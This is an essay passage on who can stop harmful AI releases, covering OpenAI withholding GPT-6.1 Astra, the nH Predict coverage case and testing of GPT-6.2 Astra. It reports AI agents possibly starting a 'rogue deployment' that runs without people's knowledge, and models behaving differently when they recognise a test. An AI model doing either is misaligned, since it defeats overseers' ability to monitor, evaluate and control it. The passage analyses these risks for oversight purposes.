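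After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to block releases over bad behaviour. Its treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it was willing to keep that promise even when that meant a real sacrifice. But this is only one case, and the public can't know how many models did badly in tests and were released anyway.

Only OpenAI had the power to stop the release. The embedded assessors didn't start until November, and even under their agreements they could only have published their objections. If OpenAI had gone ahead, a regulator with the powers in the SAFE AI Act could have blocked the model, but only if it had seen the test results and judged the model dangerous enough. Customers could have refused to use the model, but few could have measured its honesty before relying on it.

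In the nH Predict case, a care coordinator could approve more days for one patient, and an appeal could restore one patient's coverage, but neither could change the forecasts or the alleged 1% target. UnitedHealth's managers could change both. The AI Review Board might have been able to as well, depending on its powers. The court has ordered the company to produce documents that may show what those powers were.

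Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using a model internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge. Someone responsible only for releases could miss such a deployment.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To find out whether it still had its predecessor's faults, an assessor would have to compare the two models on the same tasks and allow for the possibility that they behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI could make this comparison possible by giving its embedded assessors access to the predecessor, which it never released.
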